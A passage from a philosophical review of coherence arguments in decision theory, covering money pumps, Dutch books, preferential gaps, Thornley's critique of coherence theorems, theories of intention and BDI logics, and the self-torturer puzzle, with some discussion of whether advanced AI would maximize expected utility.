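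Grace thinks that such changes usually make an agent more goal-directed. Suppose a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it becomes coherent, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to start valuing one exact sequence of trades or to develop an unrelated desire. With a settled rate it wastes fewer balls, so it has more effect on the world. She says this doesn't show that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and people still make Allais's choices despite it.

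Grace is right that an onlooker's ability to rationalize behaviour doesn't remove a conflict inside the agent. But the change she predicts depends on what the agent already cares about. A creature that wants balls will become better at getting them, but one that only has tendencies to twitch has no preferences to repair, and Grace accepts that the arguments may not apply to it. She also accepts that a creature that trades fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and ten on other days is under no internal pressure to change, as long as Tuesdays really matter to it. And she assumes here that incoherent agents have a reason to reform, which her puzzle about the man with the apple calls into question.

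### What may count as an outcome

A more direct remedy is to let utility functions depend only on how things end up, not on the whole history. Then nobody could defend the creature by saying that it wanted exactly those twitches. However, ordinary people would also count as incoherent. Grace mentions someone who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come home. The traveler ends up back at the start with less money, but wanted the trip.

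So we need a rule that allows holidays and excludes twitches. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be Moderate?*, argues that any such rule goes beyond coherence. His target is the moderate Humean, who thinks that people may prefer anything to anything as long as their preferences are consistent. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) sets out his example. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains for his sofa. This looks like a cycle. Maurice answers that staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains. He ranks his four outcomes like this:

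home (not Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (not mountaineering)

The symbol ≻ means that he strictly prefers the option on the left. His preferences no longer form a cycle. This defence seems fair, but the same method can remove any cycle. People who make Allais's choices can likewise say that getting nothing after refusing a guaranteed million is worse than getting nothing without having refused one. If all such distinctions are allowed, transitivity no longer excludes any pattern of choices.

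Broome considers two ways of stopping this. We could treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Either rule would make the twitching creature irrational, since one pointless twitch is no better than another. But under both rules, some preferences are irrational however well they fit with the rest. The creature's fault would then be that it cares about the wrong things, which the moderate Humean can't say.

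James Dreier defended the Humean in 1996 by appealing to a choice that Maurice can never face, between going mountaineering and staying at home after turning down Rome. By his own ranking, Maurice should prefer staying at home, and he is inconsistent if he doesn't. No actual choice could reveal this inconsistency, because when he chooses between home and the mountains, staying at home means turning down the mountains, not Rome. Transitivity therefore still restricts Maurice's preferences even though it doesn't restrict his choices.

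The 2017 article objects that this test doesn't suit everyone who chooses as Maurice does. Someone else might make the same three choices because she loves skiing and likes Rome even more, but gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. She has to distinguish two ways of going to Rome, not two ways of staying at home. The article answers that decision theorists already assume that the description of a choice includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can therefore use cowardice as an excuse only if he cares about it, in which case the description should mention it. This lets the Humean keep transitivity as a real constraint without calling any concern irrational in itself.

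That is a good answer to Broome, but it means we can't apply the axioms until we know what matters to the agent. A man who has never thought about cowardice and has lost track of his preferences might make the same three choices as Maurice. To tell them apart, we would have to know what each man counts as a reason, which is what Bratman's policies are about and what the axioms leave out.

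## Whether incoherent agents must lose by their own lights

Once we know what an agent cares about, we can ask whether breaking the axioms makes it lose any of those things. In a standard kind of example, from *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she likes her coffee sweet. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Suppose each of these differences matters more to her than a few pennies, and a café owner charges a penny for every swap.

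| Step | What she then has |
| --- | --- |
| Start | One lump |
| She swaps one lump for three | Three lumps, 1 penny poorer |
| She swaps three lumps for two | Two lumps, 2 pennies poorer |
| She swaps two lumps for one | One lump, 3 pennies poorer |

She prefers the result of each swap to what she had before, but she ends up with her original cup and three fewer pennies, and the owner can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

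Incoherent credences can cause a similar loss. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. If he values bets by their expected payoff, he will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and $0.60 for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. He then spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains.

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
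| He pays for both tickets | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| He receives | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| He loses | $0.20 | $0.20 |

A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a Dutch book. An agent might be willing to buy or sell two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't, each at a price in dollars equal to his credence that it will pay. If his credences add up to more than 1, a bookmaker can profit by selling him both tickets for more than the $1 they will pay out. If they add up to less than 1, the bookmaker can profit by buying both tickets from him for less than $1. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the two prices add up to exactly $1, and neither side is sure to win.

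### The missing theorem

Some AI researchers have used examples like these to predict what advanced AI will be like. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs their argument as follows:

1. There are theorems which state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
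3. So we will be able to represent such agents as maximizing expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The coffee drinker's three swaps are dominated by keeping her cup. Thornley denies the first premise. He examined the theorems people cite for it and found that none supports it.

| Theorem | Subject | Why it doesn't supply the premise |
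| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms | It doesn't concern dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorems | Credences that break the laws of probability, or that someone updates in the wrong way | They don't restrict preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms | It concerns neither preferences nor dominated strategies |
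| Complete Class Theorem | Policies that no other policy dominates | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The Complete Class Theorem comes closest. A policy here is a rule for choosing actions in the light of what one observes. In the simplest case there is nothing to observe, as when a farmer has to choose a crop before she knows whether the summer will be wet or dry. Suppose these are her utilities:

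| Crop | Wet summer | Dry summer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rice | 10 | 0 |
| Millet | 0 | 10 |
| Barley | 4 | 4 |

Tossing a coin between rice and millet would give her an expected utility of 5 in either kind of summer, so the coin toss dominates barley. Barley also would not be her best choice at any probability of a wet summer, because rice or millet always has an expected utility of at least 5. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to all possible circumstances.

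But the farmer's table already puts every result on a single scale. If she had a preferential gap between a large harvest and a summer with her family, she would have no such scale, and the proof couldn't start. Thornley thinks the confusion goes back to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility theory from the absence of vulnerabilities. Omohundro overlooked completeness, so he treated preferences without cycles as if they had to rank every option.

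Some readers objected to Thornley's title because theorems like Savage's obviously have something to do with coherence. Thornley accepts a looser use of "coherence theorem", but the first premise is still false on that use. Its defenders therefore have to rely on money pumps, which are not theorems because they depend on assumptions about how an agent chooses.

### Agents who see the trades coming

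Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that people have disputed both steps of the classic argument, that cyclic preferences expose someone to exploitation and that this exposure makes them irrational. The first step fails if the coffee drinker knows which offers are coming. She can see that she would accept the last swap, from two lumps to one, so accepting the second would leave her with one lump and three pennies less. She would rather keep three lumps, so she makes only the first swap. She ends up with three lumps and a penny less, which she prefers to what she started with.

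Gustafsson answers with a different series of offers. She again starts with one lump and knows everything in advance.

1. The owner offers to leave her alone for a penny.
2. If she refuses, he offers her two lumps in place of one, for free.
3. If she refuses again, he offers her three lumps in place of one, for free.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers three lumps to one. Refusing the second offer would therefore get her three lumps, and since she prefers two, she would accept the second offer if she reached it. Her first choice is therefore between her present cup with a penny less and a cup with two lumps, and she pays the penny. She could have kept her cup for nothing by refusing all three offers. If small changes in her wealth never disturb the cycle, Gustafsson can extend the series until she pays over a million dollars.

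The same method works against people who break the independence axiom. Suppose a woman prefers $1 million for certain to a coin toss for $3 million, but prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. She has a ticket that gives her a 2/3 chance of entering the coin toss, and so a 1/3 chance of $3 million. She knows that if she gets in, a dealer will offer her $1 million to skip the toss and she will accept. So her ticket amounts to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, which she likes less. If the dealer offers to stay away for a small fee, she will pay it, although she could have kept her original chance for free by refusing both offers. Like Ulysses, she arranges in advance to stop herself from doing what she will later prefer.

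Both women could keep their money by deciding at the start to refuse every offer, and then refusing them. Philosophers call this resolute choice. A resolute person sticks to a plan even where she would choose differently if she hadn't adopted it. Gustafsson doubts that this makes sense. When the owner offers the coffee drinker three lumps, she prefers them to one, all things considered, so she would act against her own preference by refusing. If she instead changes her preferences when she makes the plan, she escapes only by giving up her cyclic preferences, which suggests that they were the problem.

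She might also care about sticking to her plans. Gustafsson replies that merely having adopted a plan gives her no reason to follow it. Bratman would be more sympathetic, but his account of willpower depends on how someone will look back on what she did, and it is hard to say how a person with cyclic preferences about sugar would look back on a cup with one lump. The pump is a fairly strong argument against cycles because she can avoid it only by acting against a preference or changing one.

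### Preferential gaps

Completeness is different, because people with preferential gaps can avoid losses without doing either of these things. Thornley describes someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg (A) and her long-lost wedding album (B). She isn't indifferent between them either, because she prefers the egg to the egg less a dollar (A−) but still has no preference between A− and the album.

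The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a way to exploit such a person. The person first chooses between keeping the egg (A) and going on to a second choice, between the egg minus a dollar (A−) and the album (B). She might go on, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. She might then take A−, because she doesn't prefer the album to A−. She has then paid a dollar for an egg she could have kept for free. But her preferences don't force her to do this, since they equally allow her to keep the egg or take the album.

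Thornley proposes a policy that removes even the risk: never choose anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Under this policy, if she goes on, she takes the album. He argues that it never requires her to act against a preference:

1. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y.
2. Suppose also that the policy forbids X, because she prefers A to X, but that she prefers X to Y.
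3. If her strict preferences are transitive, she prefers A to Y as well.
4. So everything she could get by going on was worse than A. If she knew this and could predict her own choices, she would have kept A.
5. So she never faces this choice.

The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows all the offers in advance, and that she can reason backward from them. Suppose she gives up the egg because she expects to get the album, but the seller has lost the album and offers her only the egg less $1 or the egg less $2. Both are worse than the egg she turned down, so the policy forbids both. Thornley says we can blame such losses on her lack of information rather than her preferences.

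John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, had suggested a simpler rule, that an agent swap only for something she strictly prefers to what she has. This also protects her in Chang's example. But if she could swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, she would refuse the first swap and miss the dollar.

Gustafsson thinks that in Chang's example she shouldn't go on at all. He reasons roughly as follows:

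1. It is irrational to go on and then take A−, because she would knowingly pay for something she could have kept.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, at least one of the choices in it is irrational, unless her beliefs or preferences already are.
3. Taking A− isn't irrational once she has gone on, because A is no longer available and she doesn't prefer B.
4. So going on is irrational.
5. The rationality of a choice can't depend on what she will in fact do later. So going on is irrational even if she would then take the album.

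This gives him a rule of caution, that one shouldn't give up an option for a choice between a worse version of it and something one doesn't prefer to it. The third step relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options the agent can still reach. With these principles, he can construct a series of offers that forces the egg's owner to pay.

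| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The egg less $1 | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | The egg less $2 | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | The album | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | The album less $1 | She keeps the egg |

At offer 4 she has no preference between the egg and the album less $1, so she might choose either. By the rule of caution, she should therefore take the album at offer 3 rather than risk ending up with the album less $1. That makes offer 2 a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again she might choose either. So at offer 1 she should take the egg less $1 rather than risk ending up with the egg less $2. She loses a dollar, although she could have kept the egg by refusing every offer.

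Thornley's policy also prevents this. After turning down the album, she won't take the album less $1, and after turning down the egg less $1, she won't take the egg less $2. So if she refuses offer 1, she ends up with either the album or the egg. Neither is worse to her than the egg less $1, and the egg is better, so she has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson objects that the album is gone by offer 4, and he questions why it should still matter that she could have had it. He treats it as a sunk cost and finds it hard to see what would be irrational about taking the album less $1. He may be right that she isn't *required* to refuse. But she is permitted to, and if she knows that she will refuse, she can safely turn down the earlier offers. Gustafsson's argument also implies that going on in Chang's example would be irrational even for someone who was certain that she would then take the album.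 He accepts this implication, but it is a good reason to doubt the argument.

Thornley also needs to show less than Gustafsson does. Gustafsson wants to prove that preferential gaps are irrational, whereas the coherence argument is supposed to predict what advanced AI will do. To use Gustafsson's money pump, defenders of the coherence argument would have to assume that advanced AI systems won't let earlier choices affect later ones. But a system that prefers to avoid losses would have an obvious reason to take its earlier choices into account.

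Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularize the coherence argument, replied to Thornley that he could supply the missing step. Whenever an agent had no preference between two goods, Yudkowsky would swap them in whichever direction helped drain its money, and the agent would have no grounds to object. Combined with the Complete Class Theorem, he argued, this would give at least one coherence theorem. Thornley answered that an agent following the policy he had proposed *would* object. Yudkowsky asked for an example of what such an agent would do, and compared it with a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences.

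Suppose an agent collects fruit and prefers one bundle to another only if the first has at least as many apples and at least as many bananas, and more of one of them. It swaps three apples and three bananas for two apples and five bananas. It then refuses to swap these for three apples and two bananas, because it would have as many apples as it started with but one fewer banana. Unlike a rock, this agent pursues fruit and accepts more of it. One commenter thought that an agent with a single preferential gap would hardly differ from an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley agreed, but noted that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies.

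### Arguments without trades

Cyclic preferences can cost a person money even if nobody offers her anything. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats Omohundro's example of someone who would rather be in San Francisco than San Jose, in Oakland than San Francisco, and in San Jose than Oakland. She will waste a lot of money on taxis between them. Wentworth and Lorell (2024) try to make this point precise in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*.

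Suppose a robot is in a building where every room is one step from every other. It makes a fixed number of moves, with no randomness, and only the room where it ends up matters. If the robot always stays where it starts, its behaviour is optimal only if no other room is better, since it could have reached any of them. This holds for every starting room, so the behaviour is optimal only if all the rooms are equally valuable. More generally, if the robot sometimes ends up in X when it could have reached Y, and sometimes in Y when it could have reached X, its behaviour is optimal only if X and Y are equally valuable. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if reversals like this connect all the final states, directly or through a chain, then the policy is optimal only when all final states are equally valuable. They also prove the converse.

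They avoid the problem of the twitching creature, whose utility function rewarded each twitch, by counting only the final state. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover uncertainty, and that the proof fails if the agent doesn't know which state it is in. They also infer preferences only from choices, which makes preferential gaps look like indifference. If the egg's owner sometimes chooses the egg over the album and sometimes the album over the egg, their method gives the two equal value. If she does the same with the album and the egg less a dollar, the method gives all three equal value, which implies that the dollar is worth nothing to her. Yet she would never choose the egg less a dollar over the egg. The robot also can't follow Thornley's policy unless the building keeps a record of what the robot has turned down, because the robot can't otherwise remember it.

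A commenter on the theorem objected that it assumes outcomes have utilities and the agent is trying to maximize them. The objection is fair, because the robot that stays put loses something only if it values some rooms more than others, and its behaviour gives no sign that it does.

A more recent argument against gaps involves only one choice, so a policy about earlier choices doesn't answer it. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, suppose that life as an artist and life as a banker are incomparable. Neither is better, and a slightly higher salary for the artist doesn't change that. In their example, two people's careers depend on a coin toss.

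| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery 1 | Ann is an artist and Ben a banker | Ann is a banker and Ben an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both are slightly better-paid artists | Both are bankers |

In both lotteries, Ann and Ben each have an even chance of either career, but artists earn a little more in Lottery 2. That makes Lottery 2 better for each of them, so it seems better overall. Yet having two artists, or two bankers, is incomparable with having one of each. No possible result of Lottery 2 is better than any possible result of Lottery 1, which suggests that Lottery 2 isn't better. If one career were better than the other, or they were exactly equal, this conflict wouldn't arise. Tarsney and his co-authors conclude that the conflict is a serious problem for incomparability. They think its defenders would do best to reject Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery is better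 than another only if at least one of its possible results is better than one of the other's.

Their argument concerns what is better for people, rather than what a single agent prefers. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, finds a related conflict among preferences. Suppose a collector doesn't prefer gaining four coins and losing two stamps to keeping what she has, and doesn't prefer losing two coins and gaining four stamps either. A coin toss between the two is attractive because it would give her, on average, one more coin and one more stamp, yet she doesn't prefer either result to what she already has. Lederman proves that, on some natural assumptions about incomplete preferences, Negative Dominance conflicts with the independence axiom. He then shows that a consistent theory can keep Negative Dominance by weakening independence. So someone with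 preferential gaps has to give up a principle that many people find attractive, which counts against the view that such gaps are rational. But the collector doesn't face a sure loss, because she can refuse the toss and keep her coins and stamps.

### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

Even if every violation of the axioms made an agent exploitable, advanced AI might remain exploitable. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Bales points to company boards, which survive fierce competition even though they vote by majority. Suppose that on a three-member board, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be transitive, but the board as a whole prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards presumably keep voting because nobody exploits them this way, or because the benefits of voting outweigh the risk.

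Bales argues that the benefits of immunity to money pumps are smaller than they look. To pump an AI system, someone has to know its preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to offer. A swindler who can't pump the system may still be able to lie to it, threaten it or profit from knowing the stock market better. Making a system immune also takes effort that developers could put into making it better at something else, and choosing exactly as an expected-utility maximizer would can require an infeasible amount of computation.

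Incoherence has a further disadvantage if an AI system helps to design its successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor without the cycle must lack one of these preferences, and it might prefer A to C instead. It would then spend resources on getting A rather than C, which the original system would consider worse than wasting them, because it prefers C.

Bales also denies that we have a money pump for each axiom. He suspects that the one for completeness succeeds as a way of predicting AI behaviour, but he doesn't argue the point against Thornley. He stresses the lack of one for continuity. Someone who violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a risk of disaster, whether the risk is 10 per cent, 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent or smaller still. This may be foolish, but each penny buys some safety, so she never suffers a guaranteed loss. Gustafsson himself calls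 his argument for continuity only "almost a money-pump argument".

Bales thinks a weaker claim still holds, that efforts to make AI systems competent will probably push them somewhat closer to maximizing expected utility, mostly in situations they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a real danger. To predict anything useful from this, we would also need to know what kinds of things they value, since any behaviour fits some utility function. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adopts the assumption that artificial agents maximize expected utility because it is standard in the field, but he too doubts that the threat of sure losses would make them do so.

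### What a sure loss reveals

If someone did find a convincing money pump for every axiom, the simplest conclusion would be that incoherence can lose an agent money. The coffee drinker wants to keep her pennies, so she has a reason to get rid of her cyclic preferences if she is likely to meet the café owner. Coherence would then be an instrumental requirement, with the weakness that Kolodny and Broome found in appeals to useful dispositions. If she never meets anyone like him, she no longer has that reason.

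Gustafsson rejects this reading. He says his argument is about the structure of cyclic preferences and isn't meant to show that they are likely to have bad effects. He thinks it makes no difference whether a person ever meets an exploiter, because her rationality shouldn't depend on luck. On a view like his, the loss matters as a symptom of something already wrong with how she evaluates her options.

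This works well for the man with the two tickets. He can see that together they will pay exactly $1, so he values the pair at $1, but he values the tickets at a total of $1.20 when he considers them one at a time. He has two values for the same thing, whether or not anyone sells him a ticket. The argument assumes that the value of the pair is the sum of the values of its parts, which is reasonable for small bets but can fail if owning one ticket changes how much he needs the other. His credences also fail the accuracy test in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, which doesn't involve money.

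It is harder to say what the coffee drinker has valued twice. We would have to assume that her preferences are transitive to infer from them that her original cup is better than itself, and transitivity is the point in dispute, as it was for Grace's man with the apple. We can say that she approves of each swap but disapproves of the whole series, since she would rather have her cup and her three pennies. Her evaluations therefore conflict, though she can't tell from the conflict alone which of them to change.

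The egg's owner doesn't have even this conflict. If she swaps the egg for the album, then swaps the album and a dollar for the egg, she has lost a dollar, but she never thought either swap was an improvement. She can avoid the loss by coordinating her choices, without changing what she values.

Thornley's policy does this by letting what an agent has turned down limit what she may choose later. Two people could have the same preferences about eggs, albums and dollars while only one of them follows the policy. That person is safe from Chang's money pump and the other isn't, but the axioms don't distinguish them because they concern preferences among options. Like a plan in Bratman's sense, the policy lets an earlier decision constrain a later one, but it is much less demanding than his idea of self-governance over time. Sartre's young man could keep switching between his two plans without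 breaking the policy, provided that he never settles for something worse than an option he has already refused. To judge whether he is governing himself, we also need to know what he planned and why he changed his plans.

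## Intentions and plans in formal models of agents

The standard expected-utility model represents an agent's beliefs, preferences and choices, but not what she has already decided to do. At each new choice, she compares the options she still has, using the same preferences as before. A theorist can explain why the law student prefers to apply more widely, and can record that she posts the forms a month later. But the model has no separate state for her intention to post them during the month in between.

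### Two half-finished careers

This omission matters most for people with preferential gaps. Suppose Marta could train as a nurse or as a carpenter, and either course takes four years. She has such a gap between the two careers, and even qualifying two years sooner in one wouldn't settle the choice. Within each career, she would rather qualify sooner. If she leaves a course, she loses her credits.

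| When | Her options | What she does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Nurse in year 4, or carpenter in year 4 | Starts nursing |
| Year 2 | Nurse in year 4, or carpenter in year 6 | Drops nursing for carpentry |
| Year 4 | Carpenter in year 6, or nurse in year 8 | Drops carpentry for nursing |

Marta has failed as a planner, even though she never takes an option when she prefers another available one. After four years she has no qualification, and she is starting a nursing course that she could have finished by now.

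With complete and transitive preferences, she would have finished. Suppose she had been exactly indifferent at the start. Becoming a nurse in year 4 would then be as good to her as becoming a carpenter in year 4, which is better than becoming a carpenter in year 6. So in year 2 she would prefer to stay in nursing, and wouldn't need an intention to keep her there. Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has turned down would also stop her from switching, because when she started she turned down the option of becoming a carpenter in year 4.

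It is still hard to say which of Marta's steps was the mistake. In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum describes Larry, who has a similar gap between playing professional football and being a stay-at-home father. Larry decides on football and spends $200 on a ball and net, but changes his mind the next day, wasting the $200. In a second version, Larry's cousin rings to say "I got ear drops in Riyadh", and Larry mishears this as his manager dropping him from the squad. He gives up football, learns of his mistake, and immediately decides to stay at home. He wastes the same $200, but given what he believed, he was right to abandon his first intention, and afterwards he was free to form either one. Tenenbaum finds it hard to see why the first Larry would seem any less rational than the second. If he isn't, the first Larry's fault can't be that he broke a rule against abandoning intentions.

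Tenenbaum thinks we condemn Larry because we imagine him switching again and again until he is poor. That pattern would be irrational, since Larry needs money for almost anything he might want. But someone who shouldn't accept every drink at a party doesn't have to refuse each one, and Larry can likewise change his mind once without being irrational. The same applies to Marta, whose first switch might be forgivable when only the series is clearly a failure. According to Tenenbaum, Broome thinks that someone in Larry's position is rational as long as he repudiates his earlier intention. That condition makes sense only if the earlier intention still has some force until he repudiates it.

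### An end without its means

Suppose that in year 2 Marta still intends to become a nurse. Today is the deadline to register for the third year, and she believes she will become a nurse only if she now decides to register. She doesn't decide to register. Her preferences permit this, because registering leads to nursing, missing the deadline leads to carpentry, and she prefers neither to the other. But as long as she intends to become a nurse, she is means-end incoherent.

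The axioms have no direct counterpart to this requirement. They concern her preference between registering and not registering, and treat nursing only as an outcome of registering. A decision theorist can advise her to take the means whenever doing so has the highest expected utility, but that advice is about whether the end is worth the trouble and gives no special role to the end she has adopted.

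Theories of reasons face a similar problem. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* argues that people can't derive reasons for means directly from the reasons for an end, because this goes wrong when several ends are permissible.

Marta also has good reasons to be a carpenter, so on such a theory she would have just as much reason to buy chisels while training as a nurse. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) proposes instead that an agent has a reason to do the necessary act *for the sake of* the end. This account includes the end she is actually pursuing, which the axioms leave out.

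Tenenbaum accepts that means-end coherence governs what people are already doing. His example of incoherence, adapted from Elizabeth Anscombe, is someone who adjusts a water pipe with one hand to fill the house's supply while making holes in it with a pickaxe in the other. But he denies that intentions about the future add a separate requirement. He argues that if Marta may drop her plan to become a nurse for no reason, she may also fail to register, because the result is the same. At most, she has to register or give up the intention, since an intention she can't carry out will only leave her worse off.

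Accepting this means accepting almost everything a wide-scope requirement demands. The remaining dispute is about why Marta has to do one or the other. The disadvantages of an idle intention don't seem to fully explain this, because even if hers has none, she is failing by the standard of her own goal.

### Logics of intention

Some AI researchers have added the missing state, drawing on Bratman's theory of plans. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, build intention out of belief and choice. In their logic, a possible world is a complete course of events. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds that fit her beliefs, and from those worlds she chooses some to aim at. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out the definition of a persistent goal, which for Marta's nursing career comes to this:

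1. In every world she chooses, she later becomes a nurse.
2. She believes that she is not a nurse yet.
3. She will not stop choosing such worlds until she believes either that she has become a nurse or that she never will.

To intend an action is to have the persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. Someone who does the action by accident therefore hasn't carried out an intention.

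The definition encodes two of Bratman's demands. Marta's intentions have to be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, because she must choose at least one world and can choose only worlds she believes possible. The third condition also requires them to be stable. But this makes stability part of what counts as an intention, rather than a norm that Marta could violate. If she leaves nursing in year 2 while believing that she could still qualify, she never had the persistent goal, and so never intended to become a nurse.

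The second condition causes a different difficulty, which Creel and his co-authors credit to Munindar Singh.

If intending to do something requires a persistent goal of having done it, a lumberjack who has just swung his axe can't intend to swing again, because he believes he has already swung it. Creel and colleagues fix this problem by tying each intention to an outcome, so that the lumberjack intends a deeper cut each time.

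In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) treat intention as a basic state alongside belief and desire (hence "BDI"). The desires in their logic are goals, which must be consistent and, in the agent's view, achievable. The possible worlds in their model branch, and the branches represent what the agent could do next. They also distinguish having an intention from keeping it, which lets them describe agents with different strategies for keeping their intentions.

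| Strategy | When the agent may drop an intention | Marta in year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind | She believes she has achieved it | Stays in nursing |
| Single-minded | She believes she has achieved it, or no longer believes she can | Stays in nursing |
| Open-minded | She believes she has achieved it, or it is no longer her goal | Can leave if her goal changes |

Rao and Georgeff prove that a single-minded agent who does only what she intends, and who keeps her relevant beliefs as she acts, will eventually believe that she has achieved her aim.

 

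None of these strategies describes a good planner. A single-minded Marta would finish her course even if she found that she hated nursing, and an open-minded Marta could keep switching as her goals changed. Rao and Georgeff leave the question of when to reconsider for later work. Their axiom against endless delay requires only that an agent eventually give up each intention, with no deadline. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper about AI assistants, Ferreira (2026) similarly objects that such models explain lasting commitment but don't settle when an agent should act on a standing intention and when it should wait.

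### Side effects and means

A logic of intention also has to avoid implying that people intend every side effect they foresee. Suppose a patient intends to have a tooth out and is certain that it will hurt. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, she chooses only among worlds she believes possible, so every world she chooses contains the pain. Cohen and Levesque can deny that the pain is a *persistent* goal if she might later stop believing that the extraction will hurt. Rao and Georgeff object that this doesn't help if she always believes it. In their own logic, the worlds she aims at can include some where her belief about the pain is false. She can therefore intend the extraction without intending the pain, and still use her belief when she decides to pack a painkiller.

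But this solution also permits the shopper's incoherence. "If the tooth comes out, it will hurt" and "if the tooth comes out, I will have gone to the dentist" have the same logical form, so if the logic does not require an agent to intend the pain, it does not require the agent to intend to go to the dentist either.

A more careful statement of her belief gets closer. Rao and Georgeff mention an optional stronger axiom, on which an agent intends whatever she believes she intends. If we add it, the shopper's case goes as follows:

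1. She intends to shop, so she believes that there is a possible future in which she does.
2. She believes that she will shop only if she now intends to leave.
3. What she intends now is the same whichever future comes about, so she believes that she now intends to leave.
4. By the stronger axiom, she does intend to leave.

This gives means-end coherence, and it doesn't make the patient intend her pain, since she knows the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. But it works by making the incoherent shopper impossible. The axiom assumes that people are never wrong about what they intend, and a person who wrongly thinks she has decided to leave is a plausible example of someone who fails to take the means.

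### The self-torturer

Marta goes wrong where she has no preference, but the person in Quinn's (1990) *The puzzle of the self-torturer* goes wrong by following a clear preference at every step. In the version Tenenbaum and Raffman give in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, a woman wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock, controlled by a dial that starts at zero, where she feels nothing. Each time she turns it up by one setting she receives $100,000, and she can never turn it back. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so she always prefers to take the money. But the highest settings are agony, and there she would gladly return all the money to be back at zero. Her preferences form a cycle, although most people would share them.

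To show that no single choice is at fault, Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine a man who faces the same offers but forgets each one afterwards and never expects another. He seems reasonable every time he accepts, even though he too ends up in agony. In another example, researchers offer Barry, who has a bad back, $100,000 to take one injection that will make his pain imperceptibly worse. Barry should surely be allowed to accept, even if his pain already matches the setting at which he would have stopped turning the dial. So a good solution has to require the woman to stop somewhere in the series while permitting her to accept any one offer on its own.

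Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that she has a vague project, to live relatively free of pain. Writing a book is a vague project too. On a Sunday afternoon, an author puts down the newspaper to work, although she would prefer to read another article. Reading it wouldn't have stopped her from writing the book, but she would never have written it if she had kept reading every time she preferred to. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that rationality requires her to do enough work over the whole period, but at particular moments only *permits* her to work when she would rather read. A pattern of action can therefore be irrational even if no single action in it is.

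They contrast this with buying milk on a route that passes seven shops, where someone who has passed six must stop at the seventh. The author, however, never reaches a last hour in which she has to write, and the self-torturer never reaches a setting at which one more turn would ruin her life.

### Better preferences or whole plans

A decision theorist can answer that the self-torturer needs better preferences. If the agony outweighs the money, and both built up step by step, then at least one step must have added pain that outweighed the money she got for it. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a version of this reply by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, who would let her try the settings in different orders and describe each one. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent of the time. This difference in frequency is evidence of a difference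 in pain, which she should weigh against the money.

The objection is that she might care only about how she feels now. The reply also implies that at some setting she should turn down $100,000 to avoid a difference she can't feel, even if she will never get another offer. Barry finds this hard to accept. Still, anyone who thinks that many unnoticeable differences add up to agony has some reason to think that at least one of them matters.

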